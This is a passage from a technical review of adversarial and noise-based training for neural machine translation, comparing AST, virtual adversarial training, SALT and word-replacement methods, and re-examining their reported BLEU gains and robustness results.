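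Unlike word replacement, small feature-level noise probably doesn't change the sentence's meaning to the model, so the old reference is still a fair target. But the altered input may not resemble any error that occurs in real text. Cheng, Fang and colleagues tested this when they reimplemented AST with Gaussian noise of 0.01 for their speech translation system. On automatic transcripts with real recognition errors, it gained 0.42 BLEU on the development set and 0.18 on the test set. Their own version, trained on real recognition errors instead, gained 2.25 and 2.83.

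## What the 2018 experiments showed

Cheng and colleagues tested both kinds of noise on three language pairs. They used 1.25 million sentence pairs for Chinese to English and 4.5 million from the 2014 WMT contest for English to German. They also wanted to try the method on spoken language, so for English to French they used 0.22 million sentence pairs from TED talks.

All the models had an encoder and a decoder with two recurrent layers each. For each language pair, Cheng and colleagues trained a baseline in the ordinary way. Starting from that baseline, they then trained two models with AST, one with word-level noise and one with feature-level noise.

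### Gains on clean text

Both versions of AST scored higher than the baseline on every test set, though by very different amounts:

| BLEU on clean text | Baseline | Word-level AST | Feature-level AST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English | 40.37 | 42.22 (+1.86) | 42.96 (+2.59) |
| English-German | 24.06 | 25.17 (+1.11) | 25.26 (+1.20) |
| English-French | 36.90 | 37.03 (+0.13) | 37.64 (+0.74) |

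The Chinese-English figures are averages over five test sets from NIST, the US standards institute. Cheng and colleagues report an average gain of 1.75 from word-level noise, but their scores for the individual sets give 1.86. Their average of 2.59 for feature-level noise is correct. The 2008 set, on which the baseline was weakest, raises both averages, with gains of 3.25 from word-level noise and 3.34 from feature-level noise. On the other four sets, the gains ranged from 1.30 to 1.87 for word-level noise and from 1.97 to 2.58 for feature-level noise.

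English-French gained the least of the three experiments, even though it had by far the least training data. If noise mainly made up for a shortage of data, it should have gained the most. But the experiments also differ in language and type of text, so they provide little evidence about how the benefit depends on the amount of data.

*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared BLEU differences with human ratings for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. When the systems differed by 0.27 BLEU points, human raters favored the higher-scoring one only half the time. Agreement rose to 65% at 1.06 points and 80% at 2.34. It was higher when one system was an improved version of the other, as an AST model is of its baseline, reaching about 90% for a gain of 2 points.

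By this standard, the feature-level gain on Chinese-English is very probably real, the English-German gains are probably real, and the word-level gain of 0.13 on English-French is negligible. The thresholds are only a rough guide, because Kocmi and colleagues lacked the data to tell whether a one-point difference in BLEU means the same at a score of 25 as at 40.

Comparisons with other teams' systems are much weaker evidence. Cheng and colleagues write that AST beat GNMT, Google's recurrent translation system, by 0.66 BLEU on English-German. For unrelated systems, Kocmi and colleagues found that even a 2-point lead matched human judgement only about 55% of the time, and they advise against using BLEU for this purpose. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reports a similar result for differences of 1 to 2 points. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*,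 reviewed 769 papers and found that researchers increasingly copied scores from earlier work without checking that they had been computed in the same way on the same data. The AST paper also lists a transformer at 28.40 BLEU, about 3 points above the best AST model.

On Chinese-English, the baseline beat three earlier systems by up to 3.16, 3.51 and 2.74 BLEU, according to the scores Cheng and colleagues report, though they credit these leads to AST. The feature-level AST model beat the same systems by up to 5.74, 5.99 and 5.22 BLEU, so more than half of its advantage came from the stronger baseline.

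### Swapping, deleting and replacing words

For the noise test, Cheng and colleagues altered the sentences of a sixth Chinese-English set, NIST 2006. They made one to five changes per sentence, all of the same type: swapping a random word with its right-hand neighbour, deleting a random word, or replacing a random word with another. Both AST models scored above the baseline at every noise level, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that both can resist perturbations.

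However, both models were already ahead on clean text. A model can keep its lead under noise without being any less sensitive to it. Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, illustrate this with two imaginary models. One falls from 40 to 38 BLEU when the input is noisy, and the other stays at 37. The first is still the better choice for translating noisy text, but it is the more sensitive of the two. They therefore divide each model's noisy score by its own clean score. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the share of the score that the model lost:

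$$\text{share lost} = 1 - \frac{\text{BLEU on noisy input}}{\text{BLEU on clean input}}$$

Recomputed in this way, the results for five changes per sentence are:

| NIST 2006 | Baseline | Word-level AST | Feature-level AST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.38 | 43.57 | 44.44 |
| Five swaps | 32.96 (20% lost) | 36.16 (17% lost) | 35.81 (19% lost) |
| Five deletions | 28.65 (31% lost) | 31.77 (27% lost) | 30.90 (30% lost) |
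| Five replacements | 21.03 (49% lost) | 30.42 (30% lost) | 24.57 (45% lost) |

Under swaps and deletions, the feature-level model was about as sensitive as the baseline. With one to five changes, the share of its BLEU score that it lost stayed within about one percentage point of the baseline's. Its lead over the baseline also did not grow with noise, going from 3.06 BLEU on clean text to 2.85 after five swaps and 2.25 after five deletions. It did somewhat better under replacements, where it lost 45% of its score and the baseline lost 49%. Training with feature-level noise thus mainly improved translation in general, which also raised scores on noisy text.

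Training with word-level noise made the model more resistant to noise, especially to replaced words. Its lead over the baseline grew from 2.19 BLEU on clean text to 9.39 after five replacements. The benefit for swaps and deletions was small but consistent. At all five noise levels of each, the model lost a smaller share of its BLEU score than the baseline did, though the difference was never more than four percentage points.

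The word-level model apparently learned to treat a word that doesn't fit as if it were missing. A random replacement removes a word, as a deletion does, but also puts something misleading in its place. Five replacements lowered the baseline's score by 7.6 BLEU more than five deletions did. The difference was 6.3 for the feature-level model and only 1.4 for the word-level model. This is what one would expect if the word-level model's training replacements were mostly unrelated words, as the printed formula implies. An average training sentence also had about four replacements, so the five-replacement test was close to the training conditions.

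The choice between the two models is less clear for someone who only wants the best translation of slightly noisy text. With one swap per sentence, the feature-level model scored 42.08 and the word-level model 41.18. With one deletion, their scores were nearly the same, at 41.75 for the feature-level model and 41.89 for the word-level model. The word-level model was clearly better only when sentences had several changes or when the changes were replacements.

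Part of each loss is also unavoidable. If the test deletes the word for "March", a perfect translator will leave it out, and BLEU will penalize the omission because the reference still contains the word. Swapping two neighbouring words can change who did what to whom. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) lists the AST paper among earlier work that did not explicitly evaluate whether altered sentences keep their meaning. Without such a check, nobody can tell how much of the baseline's 31% loss under deletions was due to mistakes. A model can also raise its BLEU score by guessing the missing word from context, but users don't always want that.

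### Clean quality and resistance in other methods

Later experiments confirm that a method can improve clean translation without reducing sensitivity to noise, or the reverse. R-Drop passes each training sentence through the network twice with different random dropout, and penalises the difference between the two predictions. Like feature-level AST, it disturbs the numbers inside the model rather than the words. *Deterministic Reversible Data Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2024) reports that R-Drop raised clean BLEU from 35.26 to 37.40 in a German-to-English test. Adding random character errors to the source lowered the R-Drop model's score by 8% and the ordinary model's by 9%.

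BPE-dropout, by contrast, varies how training words are split into pieces. In the same test it scored only 36.54 on clean text but lost just 4% under the character errors. Niu and colleagues saw the effect more clearly in English to German, where they had far more training data. BPE-dropout barely changed the clean score (39.65 compared with 39.70), and when they misspelled one word in ten, it cut the loss from 26% to 16%. Here too, the training noise helped most against test noise that resembled it, because misspelled words break into unusual pieces like those BPE-dropout produces in training.

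### The synonym test that was not repeated

Training with feature-level noise might have looked better in a different test. A random replacement usually moves a word's embedding a long way, whereas AST's Gaussian noise moves it only slightly. Replacing words with synonyms, whose embeddings tend to be close to the originals, would be a more natural test. The AST paper opens with such a test, but Cheng and colleagues don't repeat it on the models trained with AST, so the paper doesn't show whether the method fixed the problem that motivated it.

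Cheng and colleagues give one example, a headline about new rules for electronic banking in China that would take effect on 1 March. They replaced *zhongguo* ("China") with *zhongfang* ("the Chinese side"). The baseline's new translation mentioned neither electronic banking nor the date. The word-level model kept the date but translated the electronic banking industry as a "chinese electronics bank". The feature-level model's translation stayed the same. This fits the idea that feature-level noise prepares a model better for synonyms, but it is a single sentence that they picked themselves.

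Niu and colleagues measure how similar a model's translations of the original and altered sentences are, which they call consistency. They calculate BLEU twice, using each set of translations in turn as the reference, and combine the two scores, so no human reference is needed. In their experiments, consistency correlated strongly with the ratio of noisy to clean BLEU, at 0.91 to 0.98 within each language pair.

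### Which part of AST did the work

AST adds two losses to ordinary training, and an ablation, an experiment that leaves parts out, shows how much each contributed. Cheng and colleagues did this for word-level AST only and measured BLEU on the clean NIST 2006 set:

| Losses used in training | BLEU | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}}$ (baseline) | 41.38 | |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$ | 41.91 | +0.53 |
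| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}}$ | 42.20 | +0.82 |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}}$ | 42.93 | +1.55 |
| All three | 43.57 | +2.19 |

About three quarters of the total gain of 2.19 BLEU came from the noisy loss and one quarter from the discriminator. Adding the noisy loss raised BLEU by 1.55 without the discriminator and by 1.66 with it. Adding the discriminator raised BLEU by 0.53 without the noisy loss and by 0.64 with it. The gain can be roughly divided this way because neither effect depends much on the other. The noisy loss, which amounts to data augmentation, is the simpler and older part of the method.

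A model that started from the baseline and trained only on altered sentences also translated clean text better than the baseline. Cheng and colleagues call this surprising and report a gain of 0.88, but the difference between their scores is 0.82. The gain may have come from missing words forcing the model to use context more, which also helps when nothing is missing, or from the longer training. The baseline in the ablation has the same score as the model from which AST started, so Cheng and colleagues apparently didn't test a model that continued training for the same time on clean sentences alone.

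The closest thing to a control for longer training is the model with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$, whose decoder trained only on clean sentences. It gained 0.53 points. Unless the discriminator lowered the score in that run, longer training cannot explain much more than half a point, which leaves most of the 2.19-point gain to the noise. But longer training could explain the whole gain that the discriminator appeared to bring on its own.

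The ablation does not show which loss made the word-level model resistant to noise, because Cheng and colleagues tested the reduced models only on clean text. The discriminator could have helped mainly on altered sentences. They reported no ablation for feature-level AST.

### Unstable training and small differences

Small differences in score are harder to trust because AST training is unstable and the final score depends on when training stops. Cheng and colleagues chose the model and its settings by their scores on NIST 2006, the validation set. When scores fluctuate, this tends to favour a model that scored well partly by chance. They then used the same set for the noise test and the ablation.

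AST's word-level gain was 2.19 points on NIST 2006, the validation set, and averaged 1.86 on the five test sets, which were not used for selection. Its feature-level gains were 3.06 on NIST 2006 and 2.59 on average across the test sets. Selecting on NIST 2006 may therefore have inflated the gains there by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points. But NIST 2006 may also just be easier to improve on, since the gains varied by more than that among the test sets.

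The choice of test sentences adds further uncertainty. Niu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the sentences of standard news test sets and found that a model's BLEU score had a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 0.7. The difference between two models on the same sentences usually varies less, because a hard sentence lowers both scores. The AST paper, however, gives only one score for each combination of losses and no significance tests. The noisy loss's contribution of about 1.6 BLEU appears real, but the discriminator's contribution of about 0.6 is less certain.

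The discriminator's final loss of 0.68 does not settle the matter. Assume that it is an average, the form that *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) uses, so that pure guessing would give $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. A result from *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) then makes it possible to say what such a value implies. With the best possible discriminator, the averaged loss would be

$$\ln 2 - \text{JSD}$$

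where JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how different the two sets of encodings are. It is 0 if their distributions are identical and $\ln 2$ if they do not overlap at all. A real discriminator can only match this loss or do worse, so

$$\text{JSD} \ge \ln 2 - 0.68 \approx 0.013$$

The inequality shows only that the encodings differ by at least this tiny amount. It sets no upper limit, because a poor discriminator would have a loss near $\ln 2$ even if the encodings were quite different. The discriminator that Elazar and Goldberg trained on tweets missed differences in this way.

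### Harmful changes, real errors and other models

All the noise in the 2018 tests was random, so the scores measure the average effect of a change. One random replacement per sentence lowered the baseline's BLEU by 4.17 and the word-level model's by 3.04. Some replacements presumably did nothing, and others ruined the sentence. Cheng and colleagues did not search for the harmful ones, so the experiments can't show how either version of AST would cope with changes chosen to do harm.

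Cheng and colleagues also did not test any of the real errors that motivated their work, such as typos and misrecognised words. The TED talks are spoken language, but the researchers did not run them through speech recognition software. For future work, they suggest replacing Chinese words with others that sound the same, a mistake such software makes. The small feature-level gains on automatic transcripts mentioned earlier come from the later study by Qiao Cheng and colleagues.

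Cheng and colleagues describe AST as suitable for any translation model, but in 2018 they tested it only on their own recurrent one. When they reran it on a transformer in 2019, the average gains on the same five Chinese-English test sets fell to 1.21 for word-level noise and 0.86 for feature-level noise. So the advantage of feature-level noise on clean text, which was consistent across all three language pairs in 2018, may have been specific to the recurrent model.

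## Worst-case noise in word embeddings, 2017 to 2021

AST's Gaussian noise moves each embedding a short way in a random direction, and hardly any of that movement raises the loss. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow had already used a more targeted method in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016, presented at a conference in 2017), where they trained a network to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. At every training step, they shifted the embeddings by a small vector in roughly the direction that raised the loss most.

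Miyato and colleagues adapted adversarial training from work on images to word embeddings. They no longer intended it as a defence, since an attacker who can only type text presumably cannot produce the shifted vectors, and offered it only as a way to make a classifier more accurate.

The embeddings were rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training text so that the network could not weaken the effect of the noise by learning longer embeddings. AST does not prevent this.

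They also compared worst-case noise with random noise, a comparison missing from the AST paper. They used the unlabelled reviews in the last column for virtual adversarial training (VAT), a variant explained below.

| Error rate on film reviews | Labelled reviews only | With unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 7.39% | |
| Random noise | 7.20% | 6.78% |
| Worst-case noise | 6.21% | 5.91% |

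When training used only labelled reviews, random noise gave about a sixth of the improvement that worst-case noise gave. A reimplementation in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) also found that worst-case noise worked better, but the gap was smaller, with error rates of 6.74% for random noise and 6.12% for worst-case noise.

Adding noise during training also changed the embeddings. In embeddings trained without noise, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good", since the two appear in similar sentences. Random noise moved it only to sixth place, but worst-case noise moved it to 19th. If a small shift could turn "good" into "bad", the classifier would get the review wrong, so training pushes the two words apart.

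### The straight-line approximation

Sato, Suzuki and Kiyono (2019), in *Effective Adversarial Regularization for Neural Machine Translation*, applied the method to translation. Join the embeddings of all the source words into one long vector $\mathbf{e}$. For 25 words with 512 numbers each, it has 12,800 entries. The perturbation $r$ is a vector of the same size, and the task is to find

$$\hat{r} = \underset{\|r\| \le \epsilon}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \ell(\mathbf{e} + r,\, y;\, \theta)$$

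where $\ell$ is the translation loss and $\|r\|$ is the ordinary length of $r$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The allowed perturbations fill a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the sentence. This is the earlier definition of an adversarial example, with the distance $R$ measured in embedding space. (Sato and colleagues' printed formulas define $\ell$ as the log-probability, without the minus sign. Taken literally, they would find the most helpful shift, but the accompanying text makes it clear that they wanted the worst one.)

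Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network. The way round it, which Goodfellow and colleagues had used for images, is to pretend that the loss is a straight line near $\mathbf{e}$:

$$\ell(\mathbf{e} + r) \approx \ell(\mathbf{e}) + a \cdot r, \qquad a = \nabla_{\mathbf{e}}\, \ell(\mathbf{e})$$

The gradient $a$ gives the slope of the loss in every direction. The product $a \cdot r$ equals $\|a\|\,\|r\|$ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is largest when $r$ points the same way as $a$ and is as long as the bound allows. Hence

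$$\hat{r} = \epsilon\, \frac{a}{\|a\|}, \qquad \text{predicted rise in loss} = \epsilon\, \|a\|$$

The noise added to the embedding of word $i$ is $\epsilon\, a_i / \|a\|$, where $a_i$ is the part of the gradient $a$ that belongs to that word. This formula approximates the worst case well when $\epsilon$ is small. When $\epsilon$ is larger, the curvature of the loss matters more, and noise in another direction may be worse.

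Each training step computes the loss on the clean sentence, backpropagates it to the embeddings to get the gradient $a$, and scales $a$ to length $\epsilon$ to get the perturbation $\hat{r}$. It then adds $\hat{r}$ to the embeddings, computes the loss again, and minimises the sum of the two losses, which Sato and colleagues weighted equally. The model updates treat $\hat{r}$ as a constant, and the method uses no discriminator.

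A translation model also has embeddings in its decoder, which receives the previously written words as input. Sato and colleagues could therefore add the noise to the encoder's embeddings, the decoder's or both. When they used both, $r$ covered the words of the source and target sentences.

### Worst-case and random noise of the same length

Sato and colleagues set $\epsilon = 1$. If a source sentence has 25 words, noise is added only on the encoder side, and the gradient has the same length $g$ for every word, then $\|a\| = \sqrt{25}\, g = 5g$, and each word's embedding moves by $1/5 = 0.2$.

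In practice, gradients usually differ in length between words. If one word's gradient were four times as long as each of the others, $\|a\|$ would be $\sqrt{24 + 16}\, g \approx 6.3g$, so that word would move by 0.63 and the others by 0.16. This noise moves the words that matter most to the translation farthest, whereas AST's Gaussian noise moves every word by about the same distance.

Now compare the effect on the loss. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the first-order change $a \cdot r$ is a sum of independent random terms. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is $\sigma\|a\|$. For 25 words of 512 numbers each:

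| | Total length | Typical first-order change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.01$ | $0.01 \times \sqrt{12{,}800} \approx 1.13$ | $\pm\, 0.01\, \|a\|$ |
| Worst-case noise, $\epsilon = 1$ | 1 | $+\, \|a\|$ |

The random vector is slightly longer than the worst-case one, but its effect is only a hundredth as large. If $\|a\|$ were 0.5, the worst-case noise would raise the loss by about 0.5, making the correct translation 1.6 times less likely. The random noise would change the loss by about 0.005 and would be as likely to lower it as to raise it. These changes cancel when averaged over many draws, leaving only the smaller effect of the loss's curvature. If AST's "standard variance" of 0.01 was in fact a variance, the random vector would have a length of about 11, and its first-order effect would be a tenth of the worst-case effect.

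These figures assume that both methods run on the same model. An $\epsilon$ of 1 is a large shift for an embedding of length 1 but a small one for an embedding of length 20. The effect also depends on where the noise is added. The original transformer multiplies each embedding by the square root of its dimension, about 23 for 512 dimensions, so noise added before this multiplication is about 23 times as strong as the same noise added after it.

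Published values of $\epsilon$ therefore can't be compared directly. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* uses 5 for Miyato and colleagues' methods and 15 for its own. In *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training*, Wang, Gong and Liu (2019) set the bound relative to the length of each word's vector, usually at 0.5%, which makes the setting easier to reuse across models.

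### Virtual adversarial training and label leaking

The method so far uses the reference translation $y$ both to find the harmful direction and to compute the loss. VAT uses the model's own predictions instead. It replaces the loss on the shifted sentence with

$$\text{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid \mathbf{e};\theta)\ \big\|\ P(\cdot \mid \mathbf{e} + r;\theta)\big)$$

Stability training for images used this divergence, and the AST paper mentions it as an option for the noisy loss. VAT first looks for the $r$ that makes the divergence largest, then trains the model to make it small. It also keeps the ordinary translation loss on the clean sentence.

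Miyato and colleagues find $r$ by taking the gradient of the divergence at a tiny random vector $d$. They cannot use the gradient at $r = 0$, where the two predictions are identical, because the divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. Close to zero the divergence is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H r$, where $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives at zero, so the gradient at $d$ is about $Hd$. Multiplying by $H$ stretches $d$ most in the directions to which the predictions are most sensitive. They scale the result to length $\epsilon$ to get $r$. Repeating the multiplication would bring $r$ closer to the most sensitive direction, but they do it only once.

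VAT can learn from sentences without a reference, and Miyato and colleagues used it this way on unlabelled film reviews. But on a set of short film-review snippets with under 10,000 labelled examples, VAT raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. They suspect that the penalty on the many unlabelled examples overwhelmed the ordinary loss, making the network more stable but less accurate. Sato and colleagues avoided this risk by using the same sentence pairs for both methods.

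They found that VAT worked better than the other method and attributed this to label leaking. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* uses this term for an effect in which image classifiers trained on one-step worst-case images did better on new images of this kind than on clean ones. The likely cause is that a single gradient step, computed from the correct label, alters the image in a simple and predictable way, so the network learns to predict the label from the alteration. The effect disappeared when the researchers generated the images without the correct label or took several steps instead of one.

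Something similar could happen in translation, since the direction of $a$ depends on the reference words. Sato and colleagues describe it as overfitting to the training data, but they report no test that would detect it. VAT may also do better because its target at each position is a probability for every word in the vocabulary, which contains more information than the single reference word.

### Gains in translation quality

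Sato and colleagues trained on about 189,000 English-German sentence pairs from TED talks. They tested two designs, a recurrent network (an LSTM) and a transformer, and averaged each score over five training runs. Each cell gives BLEU on the 2013 and 2014 test sets:

| Noise added to | LSTM, adversarial training | LSTM, VAT | Transformer, adversarial training | Transformer, VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
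| Nothing | 27.73 / 23.98 | 27.73 / 23.98 | 29.15 / 25.19 | 29.15 / 25.19 |
| Encoder | 28.73 / 24.90 | 29.03 / 24.75 | 29.04 / 25.16 | 29.95 / 26.00 |
| Decoder | 27.44 / 23.71 | 27.49 / 23.20 | 28.95 / 25.75 | 29.62 / 25.88 |
| Both | 28.47 / 24.78 | 29.47 / 24.92 | 29.61 / 25.78 | 30.13 / 26.06 |

Adversarial training on the encoder side, the closest counterpart to AST's feature-level noise, gained about one point on the recurrent network and nothing on the transformer. AST's gains also shrank when Cheng and colleagues moved it to a transformer. VAT on the encoder and decoder sides together worked best for both architectures, gaining 0.98 and 0.87 points on the transformer. VAT was better than adversarial training in ten of the twelve comparisons, with both exceptions on the recurrent network, and Sato and colleagues call it consistently better.

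VAT also helped the transformer translate from German to English, English to French, and French to English. Across all four directions tested, including English to German, the gains ranged from 0.69 to 1.22 points. These gains are modest, but they are averaged over five runs and consistent across eight test scores, which makes them more convincing than a single result of that size.

Worst-case noise may help mainly when data are scarce. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* found that it lowered an image classifier's clean accuracy on ImageNet by 0.8 points, whereas earlier work on small datasets had found gains. The paper suggests that the noise prevents overfitting, which is a bigger problem with little data. One of Sato and colleagues' results doesn't fit this explanation well. VAT's average gain rose from 0.87 to 1.23 when they enlarged the training set by back-translation, in which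 a model translates extra target-language text into the source language to create new sentence pairs.

Worst-case noise can improve translation even when it isn't added to the source sentence. Dilin Wang (not the Wang of SwitchOut), Gong and Liu added it to the output embeddings, the vectors that the decoder compares with its hidden vector $h$ to score each candidate word. The score is the dot product of the two vectors, so the worst shift of length $\epsilon$ to the correct word's vector can be found exactly and with almost no computation. It is $-\epsilon h / \|h\|$, which lowers the word's score by $\epsilon\|h\|$.

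To predict a word despite this noise, the model has to keep the word's vector at least $\epsilon$ away from all others. Wang and colleagues report 28.43 BLEU for English to German with a standard transformer and 29.52 with a larger one, compared with 27.30 and 28.40 without the noise. They credit the two lower scores to the 2017 transformer paper, so differences in software or settings may account for part of the gain. An improvement of this kind is also hard to attribute to better handling of altered source sentences.

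### A model that anticipates the noise

In training against worst-case noise, an adversary picks the noise $r$ and the model then adjusts to it. Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, argue that the usual procedure gives the adversary too much power, because each model update treats $r$ as fixed even though the adversary will choose a different $r$ once the model changes. The noise can then be strong enough to stop the model from fitting clean text.

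Their method, SALT, lets the model take the adversary's reaction into account. The name of the game comes from economics, where one firm moves first, knowing how its competitor will respond. In SALT the adversary starts from a tiny random vector $r^0$ and takes $K$ steps uphill on the KL divergence:

$$r^{k} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(r^{k-1} + \eta\, \nabla_{r}\, \text{KL}(r^{k-1}, \theta)\big), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K$$

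Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is a projection back into the ball. The projection shortens any vector longer than $\epsilon$ to length $\epsilon$ and leaves other vectors unchanged. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, for example, it multiplies a vector of length 0.5 by 0.6. Unlike a single straight step, several short steps can follow the curve of the loss.

The final perturbation $r^K$ depends on the model's parameters $\theta$, because every step used the model's gradients. SALT includes this dependence when it updates the model. With $\alpha$ as the weight of the penalty, the gradient is

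$$\frac{d\mathcal{F}}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\theta} + \alpha\, \frac{\partial\, \text{KL}}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{ordinary VAT}} + \underbrace{\alpha\, \frac{\partial\, \text{KL}}{\partial r^K}\, \frac{d r^K}{d\theta}}_{\text{anticipation}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the translation loss on clean text. Ordinary VAT only makes the model less sensitive to the current noise. The last term also moves the parameters to where the adversary's next search will find less harmful noise. Zuo and colleagues compute it by differentiating through the adversary's steps, at the cost of about two extra backward passes.

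They compared SALT with a plain transformer, with Sato and colleagues' adversarial training, and with SMART, an earlier method that penalises the KL divergence without anticipating the noise:

| BLEU | Training pairs | Transformer | Adversarial training | SMART | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-Vietnamese | 133,000 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 31.5 | 32.8 |
| German-English | 161,000 | 34.7 | 34.8 | 35.5 | 36.8 |
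| French-English | 224,000 | 38.2 | 38.8 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| English-German | 4.5 million | 28.4 | | 29.1 | 29.6 |

SALT scored 2.5 points higher than the plain transformer on the smallest dataset and 1.2 points higher on the largest. This fits the idea that worst-case noise helps most when data are scarce, though the languages and model sizes also differed. SALT beat SMART by between 0.5 and 1.3 points, which is the best evidence that anticipation helps.

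The repeated steps played no part in these gains, since Zuo and colleagues set $K = 1$ for all four language pairs. When they varied the number of steps on German-English, one or two were enough. It isn't clear that the projection contributed either. For English-Vietnamese they list a bound of 0.1, a random start with standard deviation 0.0001 and a step size of 0.00001. With 25 words in each language, the starting vector has 25,600 numbers and is about 0.016 long. They use Adam, an optimiser that at first moves each number by at most about the step size, so one step adds no more than 0.002 to the length and the vector would stay far inside the bound. However, they also report that SMART's BLEU fell as they raised $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.5, so the bound did matter in at least some runs. Their code may scale the step in a way the paper doesn't describe.

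### Better translation or more resistance

Sato and colleagues and Zuo and colleagues both measured BLEU only on clean text. Zuo and colleagues describe their aim as "generalization, instead of robustness", and they keep $K$ small to prevent the adversary from becoming too strong. Their one test of robustness was on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with examples that people had written to fool a model. On this test, SALT raised a language model's development-set accuracy from 46.8% to 49.3%.

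A model that resists noise found by one search method may still fail on noise found by a better method within the same bound. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, a classifier trained on one-step worst-case images correctly classified 73.9% of new one-step images at the largest bound, but only 1.5% of images when the attacker took many small steps within that bound. Sato and colleagues also used one-step noise and did not test their models against a stronger search.

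Takase and Kiyono (2021), in *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training*, provide the missing test on noisy text. Shun Kiyono was also one of the three people behind the 2019 translation paper. They compared its VAT method with cheap random changes to the words of both the source and the target, using a large transformer and 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs. For the noise test they replaced 10% of the source words with words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. The table adds the share of BLEU lost, calculated from their averages over seven test sets:

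| Training noise | Clean BLEU | 10% of words replaced | Share lost | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.88 | 17.80 | 34% | 1.00 |
| Worst-case embedding noise (VAT) | 27.34 | 18.08 | 34% | 0.33 |
| Word dropout | 27.52 | 18.56 | 33% | 1.00 |
| Uniform random replacement | 27.57 | 18.93 | 31% | 1.00 |
| Replacement by similar words | 27.37 | 23.13 | 15% | 0.92 |

Worst-case embedding noise (VAT) improved translation a little but did not make the model more resistant to replaced words. It raised the clean score by 0.46 points and the noisy score by 0.28, and the model lost the same share of its score on noisy input as the model trained without noise. Takase and Kiyono conclude that every kind of noise made the model more robust, because each noisy score was above 17.80, but this does not follow for VAT.

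This makes sense because replacing a word shifts its embedding, probably by much more than the 0.2 that the noise allows each word. Takase and Kiyono's printed formula applies $\epsilon$ to each word separately, which would make the noise for a 25-word sentence five times as long as in the 2019 version, but even this did not help. Cheng and colleagues, who tried Miyato and colleagues' method on a transformer in 2019, also found that the model quickly adapted to such noise.

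The success of similar-word replacement is harder to explain. Training on similar words more than halved the loss, while training on uniform replacements barely helped, even though the test used uniform replacements. Takase and Kiyono don't explain why. Their formula weights words by the dot product of their embeddings. Unlike AST's cosine, it doesn't divide by the embeddings' lengths, so it can favour close neighbours much more strongly.

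With the large model, simpler methods such as word dropout matched or beat worst-case noise (VAT) on clean text and trained about three times as fast. With 20 million back-translated pairs added, word dropout reached 29.78 BLEU and VAT 29.43. Takase and Kiyono estimated that a single run of the large model with VAT cost about $1,800 in rented computing. VAT led in two other settings. With a smaller transformer and the original 4.5 million pairs, it scored 26.72 against 26.67 for word dropout, a negligible margin. On a small German-English dataset of 160,000 pairs, VAT scored 36.09 and word dropout 35.64. When word dropout trained for twice as many steps, which took about as long as VAT, it reached 36.06.

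Miyato and colleagues had found random noise far less effective than worst-case noise, but their random noise consisted of small Gaussian shifts. Deleting the embeddings of randomly chosen words is a much larger change. Choosing the worst-case direction matters most when the noise has to be small.

A worst-case search can improve resistance if it chooses among real inputs. *Adversarial Subword Regularization for Robust Neural Machine Translation* (Park, Sung and colleagues, 2020) used the straight-line approximation to search for worst-case ways of splitting words into pieces, because typing errors produce unusual splits. In one example, an ordinary transformer translated a French phrase about small windows as "Small chicks, a dehumanizing carve" because the phrase contained two typos.

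For each word they choose to alter, their method lists the possible splits and averages the embeddings of the pieces in each. It then picks the split $s$ with the largest value of

$$g_{\tilde{s}} \cdot \big(e(s) - e(\tilde{s})\big)$$

where $\tilde{s}$ is the usual split, $e$ is the averaged embedding and $g_{\tilde{s}}$ is the averaged gradient at the usual split. This is $a \cdot r$ again, except that $r$ can only be a step from one real split to another. Park and colleagues compared the method with subword regularization, which draws splits at random from a language model:

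| French to English | Clean BLEU | Typos in 10% of words | Typos in 50% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37.9 | 30.7 (19% lost) | 11.4 (70% lost) |
| Random splits | 38.1 | 33.2 (13% lost) | 14.7 (61% lost) |
| Worst-case splits | 38.5 | 34.8 (10% lost) | 21.8 (43% lost) |

The three models scored within 0.6 points of each other on clean text, so nearly all of the benefit was in resistance to typos. The search also needs no constraint to preserve meaning, because splitting the text differently does not change it, so the reference translation stays correct.

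## Word replacements chosen by gradient, 2018 to 2020

Park and colleagues used a gradient to choose among a handful of ways to split a word. Choosing replacements for whole words this way is harder, because each word has tens of thousands of candidates and most change the sentence's meaning. In 2019 Yong Cheng and two colleagues at Google built a training method called AdvGen on such replacements and compared it with AST on the same transformer.

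### Scoring every replacement with one gradient

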